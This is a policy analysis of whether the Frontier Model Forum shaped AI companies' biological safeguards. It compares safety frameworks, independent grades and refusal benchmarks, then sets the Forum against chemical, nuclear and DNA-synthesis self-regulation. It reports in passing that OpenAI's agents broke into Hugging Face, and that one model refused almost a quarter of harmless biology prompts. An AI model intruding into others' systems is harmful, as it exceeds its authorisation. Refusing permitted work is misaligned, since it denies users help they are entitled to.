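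The Forum's general brief of November 2024 is a better candidate, because it may have appeared in time to help Amazon, Meta and Microsoft write their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists the Forum's 2024 work among analyses that describe what existing frameworks contain. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could still have taken ideas from such a description of the other three companies' frameworks. But all three had a reason to publish a framework after Seoul, whether or not the Forum advised them on its contents.

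### What the companies put in place

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it said it was activating new precautions because the model might help spread biological and nuclear threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The release came ten days after the Forum published its brief on thresholds, which is too little time to design and build such safeguards, and almost ten weeks before the Forum published its taxonomy of safeguards.

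Anthropic protected some models more than others. On prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse from the general public, Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90 percent, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1 percent. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difference to ASL-3, the stricter protections that Anthropic reserves for its most capable models. Anthropic's own policy therefore seems to have determined which models got the protections.

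OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" biological capability. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to withhold practical detail on dual-use questions, monitored all products that used its frontier models, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. OpenAI had already introduced early versions of these safeguards for models such as o3, which it rated below High. In July it gave the High rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI therefore had most of the safeguards the companies share before the Forum published its taxonomy of them at the end of that month.

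Google DeepMind's equivalent of the High rating is a Critical Capability Level, which has an alert threshold below it. According to Marshall and colleagues, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons but not the critical level. It also placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the critical level, and took precautionary measures for both models.

The three companies have continued to act on their ratings in 2026. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI kept the High rating for GPT-5.5. Each company rates models on its own scale, so nobody can tell from the ratings whether a "High" model from OpenAI is more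 dangerous than a Gemini model at the alert threshold.

The best candidate for a practice that followed the Forum's advice is *trusted access*, in which a company vets users before giving them advanced capabilities. In July 2025 the Forum classed credential-based access as experimental or proposed. By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had trusted-access programmes, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes one that offers selected developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for work such as detecting outbreaks early. Anthropic also restricts its leading model, Fable, by passing most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which it considers safer for them.

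However, OpenAI had said six weeks before the Forum's taxonomy appeared that it was developing access for vetted institutions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given other reasons for such programmes. He said in June 2026 that the industry had benefited from seeing the danger arrive first in cyber security and could build on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials.

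### Whom the companies credit

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 credits the Forum most clearly, describing the Virology Capabilities Test as shared between laboratories through the Forum. The test is also the strongest evidence of the Forum's influence by the other two standards. The AI Safety Fund supported its development, and OpenAI was already reporting results from an early version in April 2025. But xAI, which was not a member, reported results from the test only about four months later, in its August 2025 model card for Grok 4.

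A company can also run a test and not act on the result. The Forum deserves some credit for better measurement but less for the safeguards that followed, because the company that added safeguards in response to the virology paper was xAI, which is not a Forum member.

SecureBio reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its benchmarks in their model reports or risk frameworks. SecureBio also works directly with developers, so these citations are stronger evidence of its own influence than of the Forum's.

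In its June 2025 account of its biological safeguards, OpenAI credits biosecurity experts, the US and British government AI institutes and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The account does not mention the Forum, which had published its biological threshold five weeks earlier. It does mention investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless tasks. That description fits the trial that the Forum helped fund, which began eight days later, so OpenAI may have relied on the Forum's work without naming it.

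The Forum gives itself more credit. Meserole told Congress that it had "pioneered novel risk management practices and standards for frontier AI". A statement from a member company naming a decision it had changed because of the Forum would be much better evidence.

### Do members have better policies?

In December 2025, METR compared the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, recording which of nine elements each framework contains. Six of the companies are Forum members. The others are xAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and four smaller developers: Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

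| Element | Members (of 6) | Non-members (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Security for model weights | 6 | 5 |
| Safeguards for released models | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 6 | 1 |
| Set times for evaluations | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | 6 | 6 |
| A process for updating the policy | 6 | 6 |
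| Total (of 54) | 53 | 36 |

The gap would be wider if the comparison included companies without a framework. METR's list does not include Mistral, the leading French developer, or any Chinese developer.

METR's method favours some of the members, though. The first edition described the elements that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, so those three were almost certain to do well. The other members still have 26 of a possible 27 elements (Amazon lacks conditions for halting development). But G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that is not a member, has all nine, so a company evidently does not need to join the Forum to write a complete framework.

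xAI has gone further than the members in one respect. With SecureBio it built a private set of biology and chemistry questions, and its rule is to release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. An outsider with access to the questions could check this, whereas the members' biological thresholds depend on words such as "significant". The rule measures only a model's safeguards, however, and does not show what the model could do if they failed.

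Stelling and colleagues looked for more detail than METR did. They scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These are strict standards for a young industry, and the study covers only what the companies wrote down.

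The more informative figure is 54 percent, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. A body that spreads good practice should help its members raise their scores toward that level, particularly where sharing a practice is not hazardous and reveals no trade secrets. One such practice is making a senior executive responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues found that only four frameworks mention such a role, and two of them belong to G42 and Cohere, which are not Forum members.

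### Independent grades

The newest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey, with an evidence cut-off of 3 June 2026. The overall score averages the experts' grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Forum member | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
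|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | No | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | No | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | No | F | 0.33 | F | F |

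All four members scored higher than all five non-members, averaging 2.07 compared with 0.64. But Meta's score is closer to Z.ai's than to Google DeepMind's. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth, although Meta had joined the Forum in May 2024. The two companies then roughly swapped places without any change in membership, so something else must explain the change in ranking.

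The institute did not rate Amazon or Microsoft, and none of its 37 indicators is specific to biology. A more relevant finding came earlier, in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute reported that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described meaningful tests for large-scale threats such as bioterrorism. Meta did not, although it had joined the Forum more than a year before and the Forum had published its taxonomy of biological tests about seven months before.

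Companies' own accounts can be misleading. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that xAI had substantially implemented its safety framework, that OpenAI was still implementing its own, and that it was unclear how far Meta and Google DeepMind had progressed. The institute based xAI's rating on the company's answers to a survey. In the 2026 index, it concluded that no procedure connects xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

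The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all Forum members, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable. One of the main reasons to have a Forum is to reassure companies that their rivals will be equally careful. If that had worked, members should have found it easier to keep these pledges.

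### How the models respond to dangerous questions

Marshall and colleagues provide the best direct comparison for biology. They gave 52 models SecureBio's 398 high-risk and dual-use prompts, ten times each, and measured how often the models refused. They retested four leading models on 2 July 2026.

| Model | Developer | Forum member | Refused, first test | Refused, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | 94.9% | 95.0% |
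| Grok 4.20 | xAI | No | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | OpenAI | Yes | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Yes | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | Z.ai | No | 33.4% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Meta | Yes | Below 30% | Not tested |
| Three Mistral models | Mistral | No | 9.1% to 10.2% | Not tested |
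| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | DeepSeek | No | 5.6% | Not tested |

Forum members are not consistently ahead of non-members. Grok refused more of the prompts than GPT-5.5 in both tests, and more than Gemini in the first. In July, the three members' leading models were still up to 43 percentage points apart. Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the leading members, but part of that gap reflects the difference between closed and open-weight models. No open-weight model reached 50 percent, including OpenAI's. The study did not include Amazon's or Microsoft's models.

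The changes between the two tests are also hard to attribute to a shared standard. Within weeks, Gemini's refusal rate rose by 28 points, GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Claude's stayed the same. Google appears to have switched on a filter in its Gemini service for developers, because none of the model's refusals came from such a filter in the first test and almost all did in the July test. The Forum had already recorded in July 2025 that every member's framework mentioned automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Google may have been monitoring requests without blocking them, but a mention in a framework is still weak evidence of how a product works.

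A higher refusal rate is not always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most high-risk and dual-use prompts, 96.4 percent, but also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, mostly on subjects close to the dangerous material. The study did not assess whether the answers were correct or useful, and a bad answer from a weak model may not help anyone. Grok's results do not prove that xAI broke its rule of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, because xAI tests compliance with its own questions and may not restrict all the dual-use topics on SecureBio's list.

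### Other reasons for the companies to act

Part of the members' advantage probably comes from selection. The Forum's conditions for joining favour companies that already take safety seriously, and these companies would probably score well even if the Forum stopped meeting.

Government pressure also came early. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public evidence up to the end of 2024 to score 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The six Forum members scored highest. They were also among the first seven companies to make the promises, in July 2023, and early signatories tended to score higher, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of joining the Forum from the effect of signing early.

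The scoring is also partly circular. Companies had already promised the government that they would share information about risks, and two of the 30 indicators concern having a forum or similar mechanism for doing so. The Forum is therefore partly a way for companies to keep that promise. If every indicator counts equally, these two are worth up to 6.7 percentage points.

Legal duties explain recent changes better than they explain the first safeguards. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after Anthropic and OpenAI had acted. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires measurable risk levels and lists CBRN attacks among the risks they must consider. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.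 According to the Future of Life Institute, four Forum members published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but so did xAI, which is not a member. A law that applies to all five companies explains this better than Forum membership does.

Ideas also spread between companies through staff moves and outside organizations. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, METR has advised companies on frameworks since before most of them had one, and SecureBio tests models for both members and non-members. Public alarm has added to the pressure on companies. According to The Irish Times, worries about biological risks grew in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyber attacks and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

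The Forum may still have helped companies act sooner or avoid some duplicated work, even where a government or an adviser gave them the idea. But each of the main changes in biological safeguards has at least one other plausible cause, and the companies have publicly credited the Forum with very little beyond the virology test.

### Could the important work be confidential?

The Forum's defenders can reply that changes prompted by the coordination are unlikely to appear in public records, because members exchange their most sensitive information privately. A company that fixed a biological jailbreak after a private warning would have good reason not to announce it. The Forum says its private channel has led to concrete improvements.

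This could be true without affecting the evidence above, because SecureBio's prompts measure how a model responds by default. A model could become much harder to jailbreak and still get the same score. But confidential work does not explain all of the evidence. By February 2026 the Forum had also developed guidance for members on how models should answer dual-use prompts, which make up more than a third of SecureBio's 398. Three months later, members' models still differed widely on the full set. The companies may have needed more time to apply the guidance, or it may let each company set its own limits.

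Outsiders could test the Forum's claim without seeing any secrets. A government institute could privately give one member a new jailbreak, ask it to use the Forum's channel, and measure how quickly the other five companies' models became resistant. If the institute also tested models from xAI and Mistral, which would get no warning through the channel, the difference in speed would show how much the channel speeds up the response. The institute would then have to warn xAI and Mistral as well.

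SecureBio's results offer another way to test the Forum's influence. Marshall and colleagues found one category of high-risk questions, which they do not name for safety reasons, that most of the 52 models answered every time. Even the four models with the highest refusal rates answered up to 83 percent of these questions. Members and non-members therefore had the same weakness in the first half of 2026. If members correct it well before non-members do, and explain how they learned of it, the Forum will have better evidence than it has now of its influence on safeguards.

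## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and DNA sellers all set up joint safety programmes before the AI companies did. The nuclear programme has the best record, and it also has inspectors, the backing of a strict regulator and an insurer that charges badly run plants more. The chemical programme relied for years on persuasion, and its members cut pollution more slowly than other companies.

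### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

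The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

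King and Lenox used a government register in which US factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

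Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990 because companies outside the programme improved faster, while members improved no faster than before.

King and Lenox explain this by the lack of sanctions. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like its cleaner competitors and gives it something to cite after an accident. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Once the company has joined, nobody forces it to do the expensive work, which is a *moral hazard* problem. King and Lenox add that the programme was set up to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can also do by changing what people think of pollution without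 reducing it.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that membership did not help. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

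### What later studies found

In an early draft of their own paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised the study because its comparison of each company with itself depended on the few that joined or left during the period, and because its data on factory output were poor. For example, a plant that cut production by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

They also tried to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joins it. If local pressure over a factory in New Jersey persuades a company to join, its factory in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Changes at the Louisiana factory are therefore better evidence of what membership does. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership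 raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel almost four years of progress. The size of the effect is doubtful, because the draft had found smaller increases, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the published paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

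The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Membership prevented an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year over the same period, depending on the statistical method. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, the codes worked best where companies already had a reason to follow them.

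The association defended Responsible Care and also changed it. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members had to get third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

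Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same for accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But checking a company's management system is different from checking its emissions, and a certificate may do little if poor performance has few consequences.

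### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to accept stricter regulation and to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site once every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third were staff from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review.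 The staff from other utilities could recognise problems that an outsider might miss, and they took useful ideas back to their own plants.

INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them all the grades. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. The public does not see the grades. The method therefore depends on embarrassment in front of people who understand the subject and could suffer for a colleague's mistakes.

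Utilities also face financial pressure. They insure their plants through a mutual company that charges higher premiums for plants with poor INPO ratings. The insurer also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would probably have lost its insurance.

INPO reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can go further and close a plant. The most important case was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing it, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

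INPO took years to build this authority. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power. INPO also needed resources. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, 33 times the Forum's operating revenue for 2025.

### How good is the evidence on nuclear safety?

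US nuclear plants improved greatly after 1980. According to figures from PNNL, a US government laboratory, the average plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980 and almost none in 1997. The share of their maximum output that plants could supply rose by nearly 20 percentage points, to 81.6 percent.

It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. Utilities also had other reasons to improve, since the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and a utility earns more when its reactor keeps running. INPO itself collects the performance data. Khan's *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study sometimes cited as evidence, is a computer simulation of how information moves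 through the industry. It can show how INPO might improve a plant but does not measure whether it did.

INPO has also missed problems. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer who has often criticised the industry, points to a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and to outages of more than a year there and at the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so he argues that if INPO's enforcement always worked, it would correct a plant's decline before the plant broke the NRC's rules.

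The case for INPO is still stronger than the case for Responsible Care. Peach Bottom shows that INPO could force change on an unwilling member, and the regulator values its work. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If INPO works partly because of the regulator's presence, fewer inspections could weaken both INPO and the regulator.

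### DNA sellers and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium

The third case, DNA synthesis, is the closest to the Forum's subject. A customer can send a genetic sequence to a company online and receive the DNA by post. In 2009 five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. They compare each gene order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens, and they check who the customer is. A specialist reviews any order that raises concern, and the company refuses to fill it if the customer has no legitimate use for it. Members also keep records and report suspicious orders to the authorities.

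The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but it does not mean that screening removes 80 percent of the risk. Ordinary customers choose a seller on price and speed, but someone who wants a dangerous sequence can look for a seller that doesn't screen.

Screening also puts members at a disadvantage, because a rival that skips it can charge less. Software can clear most orders cheaply, but false alarms take up a specialist's time and delay honest customers. The disadvantage grows as competition and better technology bring prices down. For example, a hypothetical average screening cost of $5 an order would be 2.5 percent of a $200 price but 10 percent of a $50 price. The cost of making DNA has fallen steeply, while the cost of an expert's time has not.

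This is why companies that already screen came to ask for a law requiring everyone to do it, most visibly in a 2026 campaign. A mandate would add little to their costs and remove the advantage of competitors that don't screen. It would also close the gap an attacker could use. The voluntary protocol was still useful because it showed governments that routine screening was practical before they had to require it. But DNA orders have no public register like the one for toxic emissions, so outsiders cannot measure how many dangerous orders members stopped or how consistently they screened.

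### The conditions that recur

Five conditions help explain the difference between the cases. The table compares the Forum with each condition, using information the Forum has made public.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Gene synthesis consortium | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry standard | Companies adopted the codes on joining, whatever their record | Members commit to detailed performance objectives | Members must follow the screening protocol | Companies must publish their safety guidelines and be able to delay a release; no minimum level of safety |
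| Outside inspection | None at first; certification from 2005 | Teams from INPO and other utilities every two years | No regular inspection with public results | None by the Forum, though members must support third-party testing |
| Penalties | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Poor grades, higher premiums, pressure on executives | Loss of membership | None in its public terms |
| Regulator in reserve | Environmental regulators, who did not enforce the codes | The NRC, which can close a plant | Mostly guidance, with few binding rules | Partial: new laws in California and the EU |
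| Shared consequences of failure | Strong for reputation | Very strong: one accident can stop the whole industry | Strong after an attack, but non-members gain sales in the meantime | Probably strong after an attack, if investigators could link it to AI |

The last condition gives companies a reason to start a programme, but it is not enough to make one work. Bhopal hurt the whole chemical industry, but members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Inspection is not enough either, judging by the studies of certification. INPO combines inspection with consequences that an executive cannot easily ignore, most of which come from outside the association.

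King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far an industry association can punish its members. An insurer that raises a premium or a regulator that closes a plant does not face the same limit. King and Lenox suggest that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no commercial interest in the result.

The Deepwater Horizon commission gives two examples of what can happen when a regulator steps back. In 2004 the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, and its chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies also persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released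 more than a billion gallons of the ash.

The commission also warned against giving the job to a lobby group. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards for offshore drilling while it lobbied against stricter regulation. Industry representatives told the commission that the institute's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The Forum's policy against lobbying is an advantage here, although policy and public affairs staff hold most of the seats on its board. The Forum's biological threshold has a somewhat similar weakness to the institute's standards, since it describes what all six companies had already accepted.

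### Where the comparison is weak

Some differences favour the Forum. It has six members, while Responsible Care had well over a hundred, and a small group can more easily notice when one company does too little. It also shows no sign of attracting the worst performers. Its members' safety policies are generally better than those of other developers, whereas chemical companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than their competitors. The Forum is also only three years old, while INPO was almost nine when the executives at Peach Bottom lost their jobs.

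The Forum's task is also harder because its members compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Nuclear utilities had little reason to fear that helping one another would cost them customers, because regulation limited competition between them. The Forum's members are more like oil companies in this respect. The Deepwater Horizon commission quotes Michael Bromwich, then head of the federal offshore drilling regulator, who warned that a body like INPO might run into problems if oil companies thought its inspections would reveal proprietary technology.

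AI models also change much faster than reactors. An inspection every two years suits a plant that runs for decades, but an AI developer may replace its leading model several times between inspections. Inspectors would need to test each important release, probably before the public could use it.

Measurement is a more basic problem. Chemical plants release emissions and reactors shut down often enough for regular tracking, which helps INPO notice a decline in a reactor's safety before it causes a disaster. Nobody can judge an AI company by how many biological attacks its models have caused, because the number may stay at zero until the first catastrophe. Refusal rates and jailbreak tests are possible substitutes, but they measure only part of the risk.

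Finally, when one utility makes its plant safer, the people who live nearby benefit even if other utilities do nothing. But when a DNA company or an AI developer improves its safeguards, an attacker may just go to another company with weaker safeguards. Broad coverage therefore matters more in these industries, and the Forum does not cover every AI developer. Even INPO may find it hard to keep universal membership. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others told him that it was too early to commit, or that they might join later.

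INPO's meeting of chief executives is the part of its system that the Forum could copy most easily. An outside laboratory could test all six companies' biological safeguards in the same way and show the results to their chief executives together, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. The companies would not have to exchange release dates or other commercial plans, so the risk under competition law should be low. Embarrassment would give the executives a regular reason to ask why a competitor's safeguards were better than their own, but it would not be a substitute for a regulator.

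## Does the coordination mainly protect reputation and hold off regulation?

Voluntary coordination can hold off regulation even when everyone involved is sincere. Legislators see companies defining a risk, publishing papers about it and meeting regularly, and conclude that somebody is already dealing with the problem. If they later write a law, they may have little to work from except the companies' definitions.

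Critics have made versions of this charge since the Forum began. In 2023 Futurism dismissed the Forum as mostly symbolic. In September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed it was planning a new standards body with Anthropic and Google, Senator Bernie Sanders called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect.

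Sanders and Gomez were talking about the new body and industry standards in general, not the Forum. Sanders thinks the companies face too little law, while Gomez fears rules that the biggest companies write to suit themselves. Both could be right, because a large company would gain most from mild rules that it had drafted. Gomez also has an interest of his own, since Cohere competes with the Forum's members and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded.

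The criticism that coordination mainly protects reputation and holds off regulation fits part of the Forum's work on biology. The Forum's biological threshold came from its members' own policies, and each company still decides what counts as "significant" help. The companies also shaped the advice on what to publish and what to keep private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes the reporting tiers as reflecting "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms." A company accused of carelessness can cite this work whether or not the work has changed how the company's models behave.

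### The case for voluntary work first

The companies' defenders can reply that a law needs technical agreement before it can require anything useful. Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2023 banning any model that outperformed the average virologist on a written test. Models did so within about a year, and researchers still disagree about how much these models help a novice in a laboratory. Either the law would have restricted useful products on weak evidence, or Congress would have had to rewrite it almost immediately.

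Officials also have less experience testing AI models than the companies do, and usually cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. Voluntary work by the companies can make up for these limits, and lawmakers can later base a law's requirements on it.

The Forum made the first part of this argument in its *Response to the Request for Information* (2025), which it sent to the White House that March for the AI Action Plan. It called the science of AI safety "still nascent", with many open questions about how to test models and reduce their risks. But it also said that the government has expertise and intelligence on biological and other unconventional weapons that "does not exist outside of government". Officials may lack knowledge of AI, but the companies lack some of the knowledge of weapons. This supports testing models jointly, but it is a weak argument for leaving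 the decisions to the companies.

The history of DNA synthesis is also a problem for the defence. Technical agreement may make a good law possible, but it does not guarantee one. DNA sellers agreed on a screening protocol in 2009, and by November 2026 the United States still had no law requiring every seller to screen.

### What the Forum has told governments

In its March 2025 response, the Frontier Model Forum asked the government to invest in measuring and managing AI risks, work with foreign institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and build testing facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories. It did not argue against regulation, which an organisation that existed to hold off regulation would presumably do. Nor did it mention legislation or ask for a federal law to override state laws.

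The Forum did not ask for any binding rule, and the government testing it supported was voluntary. This is weak evidence of its motives, because the White House had just revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety, and an organisation that wanted to be heard had little reason to propose a mandate.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 advice on incident reporting is more revealing because it concerns duties that companies cannot refuse. The Forum wanted governments to define reportable incidents using concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It warned against both "overly broad" definitions and mechanisms too narrow for meaningful oversight. It did not oppose mandatory reporting, and it advised governments to build the capacity to act on the reports.

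A reporting law needs to define precisely what companies must report. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations about biology each month and its filters flag one in 10,000 as suspicious. If the law required a report on every flagged conversation, the company would file 10,000 reports a month, nearly all of them about students and scientists. If the law required a report only after someone had been hurt, the company might file none until the first attack. A regulator could instead ask for reports of confirmed jailbreaks that gave users hazardous biological help, whether or not any harm followed. That definition would be precise and would still cover near misses.

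The Forum would instead leave near misses to voluntary channels such as its own. In May it was exploring ways to share appropriate information with governments, but a company could decide what to pass on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to want more openness. In September 2026 he said the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, CNA reported.

The Forum also advised governments to develop definitions with the companies that would have to report, and to give those companies enough time for thorough analysis. Companies know which events their systems can detect, but they also benefit from having less to report and more time to report it. Governments could address the concern about time by asking for a short notice within days and a full analysis later, as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does.

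### What the members lobby for themselves

The Forum's restraint barely limits its members, because they can lobby separately. Just Security noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sent the White House their own proposals for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google used theirs to argue that federal policy should override state AI laws, an argument the Forum's response had left out.

State bills have divided the members. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harms, including biological weapons. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed its weaker replacement, SB 53, before that bill became law.

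These disagreements could innocently explain the Forum's silence, since an organisation cannot easily take a position on a bill that some of its members support and others oppose. They also make it misleading to treat the Forum's technical papers as the industry's whole position. If the Forum told a legislator that the science is immature, and a member's lobbyist argued that the state should therefore wait, the Forum would have helped the lobbyist without breaking its own policy.

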